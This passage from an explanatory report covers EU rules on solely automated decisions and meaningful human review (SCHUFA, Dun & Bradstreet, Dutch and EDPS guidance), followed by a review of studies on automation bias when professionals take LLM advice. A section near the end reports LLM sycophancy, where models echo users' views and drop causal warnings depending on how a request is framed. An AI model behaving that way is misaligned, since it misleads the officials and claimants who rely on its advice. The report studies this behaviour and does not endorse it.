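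The first condition excludes very little, because the GDPR does not define "decision" and the CJEU interprets the word broadly. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) treats any choice by a system as a decision if it has consequences for an individual, even without a formal letter. It took this view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch government on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checks.

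European data protection authorities consider that a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even when a human is involved. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their joint guidelines, which state that an organisation cannot escape the prohibition by "fabricating human involvement" and that its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". If the benefits officer signs every recommendation without considering it, the decision is still solely automated.

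Refusing unemployment benefit clearly has a legal effect, because it changes what the warehouse worker is entitled to. Other effects are harder to assess. In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that a light, routine check that takes a little of someone's time does not normally affect them significantly, but that effects that last, recur or carry over into another context may be significant. If the tool marked the worker as a fraud risk and the office automatically shared that mark with other agencies, the sharing alone would probably affect her significantly, even before anyone refused her anything.

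The Dutch advice also draws on 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about Ola and Uber drivers. In those cases, automated decisions affected how much work drivers got or involved accusations of serious misconduct that could lead to the loss of their taxi licences. The authority infers from these rulings that Article 22 can also cover favourable decisions, because the test is whether that type of decision could significantly affect people. On this view, an office that let its tool approve clear claims within minutes would still need to fit one of the exceptions.

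### When an organisation may leave the decision to a machine

Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office would normally need such a law, because it has no contract with the claimant and consent is doubtful when someone without an income gives it to the authority that can pay her.

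When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU holds that such a law must include them among its safeguards. This human intervention can come after the automated decision, whereas the involvement that keeps a decision from being solely automated must come before the decision affects the person.

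The rule is stricter for health data. A solely automated decision may rely on them only if the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases. The warehouse worker's file contains a doctor's note, so a general law allowing automated benefit decisions might not be enough in her case.

Dutch law exempts public authorities from the prohibition unless the decision is based on profiling, and leaves each authority to set its own safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this insufficient by itself, because the GDPR requires the law to set out the safeguards. General administrative law can often supply the missing safeguards if the public authority applies it properly.

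Whether a decision is based on profiling can depend on why a system uses a particular fact. A tool that selects tax returns above a certain amount is profiling people if it does so because those who declare that much are thought to be riskier, but not if it does so because a different tax rate applies above that amount. In the second case it is only applying the law to a fact. A benefits tool that checks whether someone has twelve months of contributions is not profiling them either.

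### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

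The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank sent the refusal.

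The CJEU also considered what would happen if it treated the score as merely preparatory. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it would not be making an automated decision. The bank might have to explain the decision but would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant would then have nobody able to tell her why she had been turned down, and the court wanted to prevent this.

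An analysis on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The judgment does not make every score a decision. The same calculation might fall outside Article 22 if a lender treated the score as one consideration among several and often lent to people with low scores.

### What if officers nearly always follow the tool?

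If the benefits officers follow 97% of the tool's recommendations, a recommendation to refuse looks rather like SCHUFA's score, because it nearly always leads to a refusal. The tool produces a paragraph instead of a number, but this does not matter much because the CJEU interprets "decision" broadly.

The office could argue that its case differs from SCHUFA, which involved three parties and a gap in protection between two of them. The office both uses the tool and takes the decision, so the claimant knows whom to ask. This difference is real, but it helps the office less if its software supplier will not tell it how the tool works. The office would still have to show that its officers' involvement is more than a token gesture.

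A better defence is that a high rate of agreement does not prove that officers defer to the tool. They may read every file and agree because the tool is usually right. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. Officers in one office override exactly those 30, while officers in another override 30 at random, which would correct about one mistake on average. Both offices follow the tool 97% of the time, but only the first has meaningful review.

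To rely on this defence, an office therefore needs evidence of what its officers do when the tool is wrong. It should also examine refusals separately, because a tool that recommends granting most claims can produce a reassuring overall figure even if officers accept every recommendation to refuse.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on recommendations. Under this presumption, the organisation treats the tool as if it acted alone and applies effective oversight. One of the paper's examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so its presumption does not bind a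 court. The presumption is still a sensible working rule for the benefits office, because if the office is wrong about Article 22, it may make thousands of unlawful decisions before a court rules against it.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would often exempt summaries from the high-risk rules as preparatory. Calling a summary preparatory would not settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because in SCHUFA the CJEU refused to treat a score as merely preparatory when it largely determined the outcome. But a neutral summary is further from a decision than a score is, because the officer still has to apply the rule on good cause. The argument for applying Article 22 is stronger if the summary ends with "no evidence of good cause" and the officer reads nothing else.

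### A right to know the logic involved

If a decision is solely automated, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

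An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that ruling but considered that the company had done its duty. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the CJEU what an adequate explanation had to contain.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. But the complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how, because otherwise they cannot effectively contest the result. The CJEU suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

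The company had also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Under the judgment, it must give any information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy with an LLM tool. The reasons the tool drafted may not reflect what produced its recommendation, even though they would be concise and easy to read if the office sent them to the warehouse worker. An honest explanation would have to say which documents the tool processed and what instructions it received. The office could add the results of repeated runs with and without a particular document, which would come close to the CJEU's suggestion about different data.

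The Dutch data protection authority has also drafted guidelines on such explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, they distinguish general explanations of the decision-making process from specific ones. The benefits office could prepare a general explanation once and publish it, but it would not tell the warehouse worker what happened to her doctor's note.

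The GDPR guarantees this explanation only when the decision is solely automated in the sense of Article 22. An office with meaningful human review therefore owes the claimant less information about the tool under this provision than an office without it. This is defensible if an officer really decided and can give her own reasons. If her review was a formality, the office owes the claimant the full explanation. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the office must be able to show that the review was real. But the evidence is in the office's logs, so the claimant may not know there is anything to question. Article 86 of the AI Act will reduce this problem for high-risk tools, because its right to an explanation does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated.

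### How regulators recognise meaningful intervention

The Dutch consultation draft of March 2025 contains detailed questions for testing whether a person's involvement is meaningful. The questions are not a checklist, and not all of them suit every process. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance followed on 23 July 2025 and that, under it, the people who assess cases should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

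The draft gives the example of an algorithm that marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A person might quickly notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The benefits officer likewise needs to be able to call the claimant or ask the employer about the night shifts. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if she may look only at what the tool processed. It also recognises that asking for more information can burden the claimant, so officers need training to judge when to ask.

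To be competent, the officer must know enough about benefits law to make the decision without the tool, and enough about the tool to assess its output. If one person cannot do both, the draft suggests a team. In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states the second requirement strictly, saying that an official has to know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

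Nobody can fully explain how an LLM arrives at a particular recommendation, so a literal reading of that test might rule out meaningful intervention altogether. The consultation draft is less strict, accepting that machine learning makes review harder but not that it always makes review impossible. A workable standard would require the benefits officer to know which documents the tool receives, what it tends to miss and when its output enters her reasoning.

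The draft sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. Its questions include whether staff have to complete a minimum number of assessments each day. An officer who has to review sixty recommendations a day would have trouble passing this test, even if her contract allows her to disagree with them. The GDPR may therefore offer a way to challenge a workload that Article 26 of the AI Act does not expressly regulate.

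Formal authority to override an algorithm is not enough to ensure human control. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

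The EDPS adds the condition that the reviewer must want to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), a system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many let them through without a proper review because management set targets for volume. A benefits officer with the time to review a file and the power to grant the claim can still give the claimant little protection if her manager rewards her for refusals.

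Some of these conditions can be measured. The EDPS checklist of 2026 recommends tracking how often staff override the system and how often they detect errors, and periodically testing how they decide without it. For decisions with legal effects, it recommends that more than one person review the case independently. It also states that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly should not be in use. Because a low override rate may reflect inattentive staff and a high one a poor tool, the office can interpret the rate only by checking a sample of the decisions against the files.

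These tests already matter in practice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) examines more than 100 tools that the Dutch tax administration uses to select cases for attention, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of them. The authority did not accept this as sufficient. It told the administration to assess whether the intervention was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. Fewer than 10% of the tools belonged to a process that had undergone a data protection impact assessment, so the administration may struggle to reconstruct what its staff were supposed to check.

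### Is a good monitor better than a nominal approver?

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act seem to require different things of a person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain the difference by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. With a human in the loop, there would be no decision, so the person's role is constitutive, whereas with a human on the loop, the decision would go ahead anyway, so the role is corrective. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

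A small change in procedure can move someone from one role to the other. A benefits officer is a gate if a refusal takes effect only when she approves it, but a switch if it takes effect after five days unless she vetoes it, even though her screen may look almost the same.

Baum and Laux observe that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR naturally calls for a human approval step, since it concerns whether a person took part in the decision. But approval can be automatic in all but name, as when an officer clicks "approve" sixty times a day. They interpret Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring an overseer with a corrective role, who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene effectively. They conclude that good monitoring can protect people better than nominal approval.

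Some invented figures make the claim easier to test. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 refusals in a month and 40 are wrong.

| Arrangement | Files a person reads properly | Wrong refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approve every refusal after a glance | 0 | 4 |
| Refusals take effect after five days unless a reviewer stops them; the reviewer reads those with medical evidence | 250 | 20 |
| Officers read every file before approving a refusal | 1,000 | 32 |

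In the second arrangement, the 250 files contain 25 of the 40 mistakes, and the reviewer finds 80% of those 25. This is far better than nominal approval, which supports Baum and Laux. But the third arrangement stops even more mistakes, with the reviewer reading four times as much and still finding 80%. The advantage of monitoring depends on comparing it with a weak form of approval and on having a reviewer who knows where mistakes are likely to be.

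The second arrangement also leaves 750 refusals that no person considered. These decisions are solely automated, so Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies. An office cannot replace approval with monitoring just because monitoring catches more errors. If the reviewer looked at the refusals only at the end of the month, the review could improve the tool's later recommendations, but the earlier wrong refusals would already have taken effect.

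The contrast between the GDPR and the AI Act is smaller in practice than their wording suggests. Baum and Laux base this contrast on the text of Article 22 of the GDPR, but data protection authorities already refuse to count a perfunctory approval as human involvement. The remaining difference is that Article 22 protects each person against a decision that nobody considered, while an overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act can do the job well without seeing every case. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight or the place of overseers within an organisation.

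Baum and Laux's analysis is conceptual, so it cannot show how often monitors outperform approvers. They acknowledge that monitoring demands constant attention from people who have little else to do in the process. They also see a conflict when the same person both approves and monitors, because an officer who has to keep claims moving is part of the process she is meant to watch. They propose adding an independent overseer at another level, such as a supervisor in the benefits office who does not share the daily target.

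### Decisions that only a person may take

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which protects people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers who get jobs from an app, has a more direct rule. Baldini (2025), in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, includes the directive, the GDPR and the AI Act among the EU laws that require human oversight.

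Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for decisions that the person has consented to or that are necessary for a contract. A platform may let software flag a driver for suspected fraud, but a person must decide whether to block the account.

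The directive also addresses some of the conditions for a real human decision. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so, a protection that would have been useful to advisers in the Polish employment offices.

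Under the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system took "or supported", so a platform must explain the decision even if a person signed off on it. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive does not specify how carefully a person must consider a recommendation before adopting it, so a manager could block fifty accounts in an hour with one click each. But workers can use the written reasons and the review to challenge such decisions.

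Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The directive also does not help people outside platform work. An employee whom an ordinary warehouse dismisses using scheduling software has to rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, in time, the AI Act.

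### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal would replace Article 22's "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a rule that organisations may base significant decisions on automated processing alone in only three situations. These are the same three that are exceptions to the right today.

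This would change the wording from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. The practical effect would be smaller, because the CJEU already treats automated decisions as unlawful outside the exceptions. However, readers might conclude from the new text that automation is the normal case, and a court might eventually interpret the conditions more generously.

The proposal would have a clearer effect on contracts, because an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender whose staff can assess loan applications could then more easily justify leaving the decision to software, although the applicant would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

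The benefits office would gain little from this change, because it has no contract with its claimants and would still need a law that authorises automated decisions. Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, and the present Article 22 applies until they do.

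## Do people still judge for themselves when a language model advises them?

People advised by an LLM still use their own judgement, but not reliably. In one experiment, doctors who had the right answer gave it up in about a third of the cases where the LLM was wrong, and those who had the wrong answer failed to adopt the LLM's correct one about equally often. Most experiments with LLMs involve doctors and fictional patients. Evidence on judges is more recent and mainly concerns how much work they get through, and there is even less evidence on benefits officers.

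### Four mistakes people make with advice

The benefits officer can go wrong with her tool in four ways. She can follow a recommendation to refuse a claim that she should grant. She can overlook the doctor's note because it isn't in the summary. She can accept recommendations only when they fit her prejudices, for instance about people who leave their jobs. And she can reject a correct recommendation because she distrusts software or overrates her judgement.

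The first two mistakes are forms of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses "commission error" for following wrong advice and "omission error" for failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. Researchers call the third mistake selective adherence. The fourth is often a sign of algorithm aversion.

An experiment that reports only average accuracy cannot separate these mistakes. If the tool led an office to correct ten decisions and get ten others wrong, average accuracy would not change, but ten claimants would be worse off.

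### Doctors who get wrong advice from an LLM

The most direct test is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), planned in *Trust or Verify?* and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

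Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect on a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Half the cases in the flawed group also contained no planted error. If the whole gap came from the cases with planted errors, the gap in those cases would be about 28 points.

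However, every group in the trial used an LLM, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have done alone. In the three flawed cases, one group saw wrong advice while the other saw correct advice, so the gap between them combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduced the harm, only that training did not remove it. A short course may therefore not be enough for an office to meet the AI Act's duty on awareness of automation bias.

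In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered each question before seeing the answer from CORA, an LLM tool that retrieves and cites medical texts. They then rated whether each cited text supported CORA's answer, after which they could change their own.

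The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They switched to the correct answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their correct answer in 65% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. If they had followed CORA blindly, the 65% would have been close to zero.

The citations made a large difference to whether doctors kept the right answer when CORA was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. A source can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. In the benefits office, a link to the rule on resignations would likewise make a refusal look well founded, even if the rule contains an exception that covers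 the claimant.

The figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers relied on the doctors' ratings of the citations rather than varying citation quality themselves, and a doctor already inclined to switch may have rated the sources more generously. Some of the overall improvement could have come from thinking about each question twice.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* suggests that people notice when advice changes their minds but can't easily tell whether it has helped them. Of 185 medical students who used an AI chatbot, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same.

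An earlier experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect, but it did not use an LLM. The researchers invented the suggestions and told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

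### People who copy a tool's racial bias

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, bias in recruitment may show only across many decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct such a bias. Their 528 participants were US adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, which the CVs signalled through names and memberships. The fifth was unqualified.

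The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which were yes-or-no marks without written reasons. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three LLMs had favoured white candidates in a separate simulation. For severe bias, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured each group almost exactly as often as the tool did. For well-paid jobs, the tool favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants about 75%. When the bias was severe, participants chose candidates from the group the tool favoured about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and 85% for low-paid ones.

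Even participants who rated the tool's recommendations as poor were strongly influenced by some of them. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but changed them by 49 points on average when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to notice. Participants' own racial attitudes did not predict their choices, so there was little sign that they accepted only advice that fit their prejudices.

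The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the tool did not lower the quality of participants' choices. Using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable in a single case. The experiment shows how a bias can survive human review when every individual choice looks defensible, but not that people would pick a clearly weaker candidate because a tool favoured one race. The researchers also excluded the trials in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, about 15% of the total, whereas an employer cannot remove its inattentive reviewers in the same way.

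### Professionals who reject good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nearly the opposite problem. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The tool was a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, rather than an LLM. It graded applicants on characteristics such as education and income.

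Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well. Some decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" tool, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" tool, which ignored both. The researchers told those who had a tool which kind it was.

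The professionals made little use of either tool. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but those with a tool earned no more than those without one. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the discriminatory one.

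The grades still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair tool showed no such preference, while those who used the generic tool discriminated against women and Italians. The fair tool did not reduce nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

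The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair tool partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with them. But they also found that personal preferences influenced choices just as much with either tool as without one. Neither tool gave people a new excuse to discriminate, and the fair tool did not stop them from acting on preferences they already had. The researchers cite earlier work in which street-level bureaucrats trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. This would be a milder form of selective adherence, since an experienced officer's judgement is not necessarily a prejudice.

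Doctors also sometimes fail to use good advice from LLMs. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors whose own answer was wrong failed to adopt CORA's correct one in 36% of cases. An older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Some of those doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may never have asked GPT-4 the questions that would have produced them.

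Differences between the tasks may explain why the American participants followed a tool so closely when the European professionals largely ignored theirs. The CV experiment had equally good candidates, a short time limit and a plain yes or no. In the European study, applicants differed in several ways and each characteristic had a grade, so participants had more material for forming their own opinion. Professional confidence may also have contributed. Neither study varied these factors, so these explanations are guesses.

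| Study | Tool | Following wrong or biased advice | Missing what the tool omits | Selective adherence | Rejecting good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | LLM | Measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chanda and colleagues | LLM | Measured | Not measured | Not measured | Measured |
| Wilson and colleagues | Simulated; bias partly copied from LLMs | Measured | Not measured | Little sign of it | Not measured |
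| Gaudeul and colleagues | Not an LLM | Measured | Not measured | Mixed evidence | Measured |
| Radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Not an LLM | Measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The empty column matters most for a tool that summarises files. In all these studies, people received an explicit recommendation, which they could reject. To measure the effect of omissions, researchers could give two groups of officers the same file, but leave the doctor's note out of one group's summary. They could then compare how many officers in each group find the note and how many refuse the claim.

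### Judges who work with an LLM

The largest experiment with legal professionals took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received an AI tool and only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Only about a quarter of the judges had used an LLM before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

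JudgeGPT combined GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani judicial opinions and statutes. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that, with specific training, the tool increased the number of resolved cases by 6.3% with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. This result comes from real courts and is more encouraging than the trials with planted errors. But neither outcome measures how often judges accepted a wrong answer from the tool, since even a well-written judgment can rest on a precedent that does not fit the case.

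Judges can also use an LLM after they have made up their minds. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen, China, where the judge decides first, then an LLM writes reasons for the decision and the judge revises them. The LLM cannot shape the judge's first view of the outcome, but it can make a weak decision look well reasoned, so that the judge never reconsiders it. The article is a case study of one court and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these judges decide differently from judges who don't use an LLM.

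### Why an LLM might be harder to resist

Three features of LLMs could make people rely on them more than on older tools: they give fluent reasons, they tend to agree with the user, and they produce summaries that people read before the documents. Researchers have partly measured the effect of each feature, but the claim that LLMs cause more automation bias than scores do is still largely an inference.

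A score of 0.8 gives the officer only a number to accept or question, but an LLM also gives her two polished paragraphs on why the claimant had no good cause. People naturally read confident writing as a sign of knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants named fluent and plausible answers as a source of bias. Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves, though three recalled a case in which an LLM's output had nearly swayed them.

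*Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong recommendation with and without fluent reasons. Automation bias can also occur without fluent language, since a suggested category alone misled most of the radiologists.

Some research suggests that explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which explanations could increase doctors' trust in AI recommendations, including wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not restore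 their accuracy. Those explanations were images rather than prose, so the result applies to LLMs only by analogy.

Another problem is that LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) reviews research showing that people prefer answers that match their expectations, and that this preference may influence models through the human feedback used in training. If the officer types "this looks like a refusal, do you agree?", a yes may do little more than repeat her own view. She could then feel more certain without having learned anything. In medicine, the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) makes a related point.

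Okumura also tested how the purpose of a request changes the answer, using statistics that showed a correlation but did not prove a cause. Depending on the model, the four models tested included a warning about this in 92% to 100% of trials when the request called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it called for practical advice. A short request to reconsider cause and effect restored the warning in most cases. The experiment did not test people, and its scenarios concerned the use of AI in organisations. But it suggests that an official who asks for a recommendation may not see warnings that the same model would give if asked to examine the evidence.

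Summaries may have the strongest influence because they come early. If the summary describes the warehouse worker's case as a quarrel about shifts, the officer may read the emails as evidence of a quarrel and give less attention to remarks about the worker's health. The officer would not be following any recommendation, and she might believe she had formed her own view. The experiments above did not test summaries, so this is an inference from how people generally handle information. A tool can also widen an officer's view, as the one in Colorado apparently did for two officers.

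### Does reliance grow, and do skills fade?

People may come to rely on a tool more or less as they gain experience with it. An officer who finds several mistakes in its output may start to check it more closely, while one who finds it right for months may stop opening the files. Ash and colleagues report that judges in the Pakistani courts who had specific training used the assistant more intensively and kept using it over time. Continued use doesn't necessarily mean growing dependence, because a judge can use a research tool every day and still check every case it cites.

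Loss of skill is harder to measure. A proper test would compare people's unaided work before and after months of using a tool, and would include a similar group that never used it. The experiment with planted errors lasted 75 minutes, and the dermatology and CV experiments each took around half an hour. Better results with the tool do not show that people have kept their skills, because they can make better decisions with help while getting worse at making them alone.

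In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small set of trial interviews, most of the doctors did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although loss of skill came up as a possible risk. The article cites a review that describes this loss as a gradual, long-term danger, because people who rely on a tool get less practice at diagnosis. Studies of skill loss that Buijsman and colleagues cite suggest that the danger is real in some jobs, but how fast it would affect people who work with LLMs is unknown.

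New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. The medical students who were weakest without AI improved their answers most when they used it, but that doesn't show that they learned to diagnose. Likewise, a trainee benefits officer who starts every case from a draft could produce acceptable letters for a year without ever working out from the documents alone what counts as good cause.

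Loss of skill would also make wrong advice more dangerous. In the dermatology study, a doctor could resist CORA's mistake only if they already had the right answer. If unaided accuracy fell, people would start with fewer right answers, and more of the tool's errors would go uncorrected even if nobody trusted it more.

### What changes in a real office

In most of these experiments, the advice is wrong more often than an office would accept. Researchers planted errors in half the cases for one group of doctors in Pakistan and in almost a third of the radiologists' later cases. A short study needs frequent errors to collect enough data, but people who meet an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert. An officer whose tool is wrong in one claim out of fifty may find it much harder to keep checking, so laboratory results could underestimate the share of errors she would miss. Newer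 models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, so users would expect the remaining mistakes even less.

Time pressure differs as well. The doctors in the planted-error trial had over 12 minutes per case. An officer who handles sixty recommendations in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including the letter and any phone calls. Okumura cites a review of automation research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high. Those systems were not LLMs, but there is no obvious reason why tired people would check an LLM more carefully.

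An official who has to answer for a refusal may take more care than an experiment participant, since nobody loses an income if the participant picks the wrong fictional candidate. But she may also find it safer to follow the tool if her manager questions every override. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A benefits officer may not learn of her mistake either if a claimant she wrongly refused does not appeal.

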